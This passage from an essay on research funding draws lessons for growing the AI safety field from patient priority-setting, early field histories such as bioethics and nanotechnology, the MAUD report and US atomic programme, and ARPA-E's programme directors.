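Other priorities were too broad to study until someone turned them into precise questions. One funder issued a call for proposals without consulting the people who had set the priority, and worded it so badly that nobody could answer it. Some better calls also drew a weak response, apparently because few researchers had the skills or interest. The MS Society, a multiple sclerosis charity, went further and worked with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded.

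A list of research priorities cannot settle a dispute about whether a problem deserves study. The organisers of a priority-setting exercise on chronic Lyme disease, whose cause and treatment are contested, could not persuade any clinical researchers to join their steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed the priorities they set. People calling for work on catastrophic risks from AI have met similar resistance from academics who doubt that the risks are real.

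These obstacles are similar to those in AI safety. But patients who list research priorities usually need someone else to do the research, whereas AI safety calls often come from researchers who can start the work themselves, as Irving and his colleagues did at OpenAI. Being able to start the work removes one difficulty, but it doesn't bring in new people.

### How small fields grew

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser examined the history of several young fields and movements. He concluded that the obvious ways to grow a field, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. Bioethics, for example, gained two influential American centres around 1970, when scandals over medical experiments were creating demand for its advice.

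Muehlhauser also included fields that struggled. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, attracted public attention but did not win over the scientists who study how cold affects living tissue. Their professional society eventually barred cryonics advocates from membership. Early promoters of nanotechnology wanted machines that could build objects atom by atom. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology, much of the money went to chemistry and materials science that had little to do with such machines.

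AI safety has avoided the fate of cryonics because some of the best-known AI researchers support it. The nanotechnology case is a more useful warning, since it shows how relabelled work can harm a whole field.

Muehlhauser's cases can suggest methods worth trying, but we can't use them to estimate how often those methods succeed. He picked a handful of fields and relied on existing histories, which are plentiful for influential movements but unlikely to exist for a small group that held a couple of workshops and gave up.

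### The report in the safe

The early American atomic programme is often used as an example of a call that nearly failed. In July 1941, a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The British sent its findings to Lyman Briggs, chair of the American uranium committee, who locked them in his safe and did not show them to the other members.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Birmingham, flew to the United States that August and found out what had happened. He bluntly told the committee to concentrate on a bomb, then went to see Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory at Berkeley. Lawrence raised it with other senior scientists close to Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office.

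Bush could go directly to President Roosevelt, and on 9 October he got approval to speed up the research, although building a bomb would need a further decision. By December he had put Lawrence, Arthur Compton of Chicago and Harold Urey of Columbia in charge of parts of the work. All three were leading university scientists who brought laboratories and trusted colleagues with them, which was much faster than hiring strangers one at a time.

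None of the three had to move far from his own field. Lawrence built particle accelerators and adapted the technology to separate types of uranium. Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a heavy form of hydrogen, also worked on separation. Compton, a physicist, took charge of research on the chain reaction. Even in wartime, Bush gave people problems near their own expertise, an approach that Myers's estimates also support.

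Wartime agencies had more control over research than most funders do now. Ginexi's *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* describes how the government's wartime medical committee used contracts, which let it set the goals and direction of the work, whereas grants leave scientists to identify the right problems. A contract works well when the funder knows what it wants, such as a working device to monitor a data centre. It would be a poor way to pay for new ideas about controlling superintelligent systems, because nobody can yet specify what the work should produce.

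AI safety funders can copy some of this in peacetime by making a specific person responsible for acting on a report, and by recruiting a group leader instead of waiting for applications. They cannot easily reproduce the fear that Germany would get the bomb first, which persuaded scientists to abandon their own research almost overnight. The physicists also had a clear test of success, whereas researchers still disagree about what would prove an advanced AI system safe.

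Oliphant's persistence may have been decisive, but people retell the story because the programme succeeded. Suppose that 100 research proposals each needed government support and 10 got it. If nine of those 10 had a determined champion, but so did 81 of the 90 that failed, the proportion would be 90% in both groups, and having a champion would have made no difference. To learn what helped, historians would also have to study the reports that nobody acted on.

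### Directors with discretion

DARPA gives its programme directors some of the freedom Bush had, but in peacetime, and ARIA has copied the arrangement. DARPA's reputation rests heavily on successes such as the network that led to the internet, so judging DARPA by its reputation again leaves out the failures. Researchers know more about ARPA-E, a similar American agency for energy technology, because they could study the proposals it rejected as well as those it funded.

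Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors were more willing to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of five. The first gets 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, and the second gets three 4s, an average of 4. A committee that follows the averages will choose the second, but a director can decide that the first is worth the risk.

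In 2020, Goldstein and another group of colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy start-ups. The funded companies obtained more patents than either group. They did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but no better than the other clean-energy start-ups. This is modest support for the model, from a small number of companies funded in one year. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the directors' advice from the effect of choosing good companies and giving them money.

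A director's discretion should be particularly useful in a field that moves as fast as AI, as it was when ARIA cancelled its machine-learning organisation. But a director needs enough knowledge to overrule reviewers for good reasons, and AI safety already has trouble hiring grantmakers with that knowledge. Its funders would also find it harder to judge a director's record, because they have no measures as clear as ARPA-E's patents and customers.
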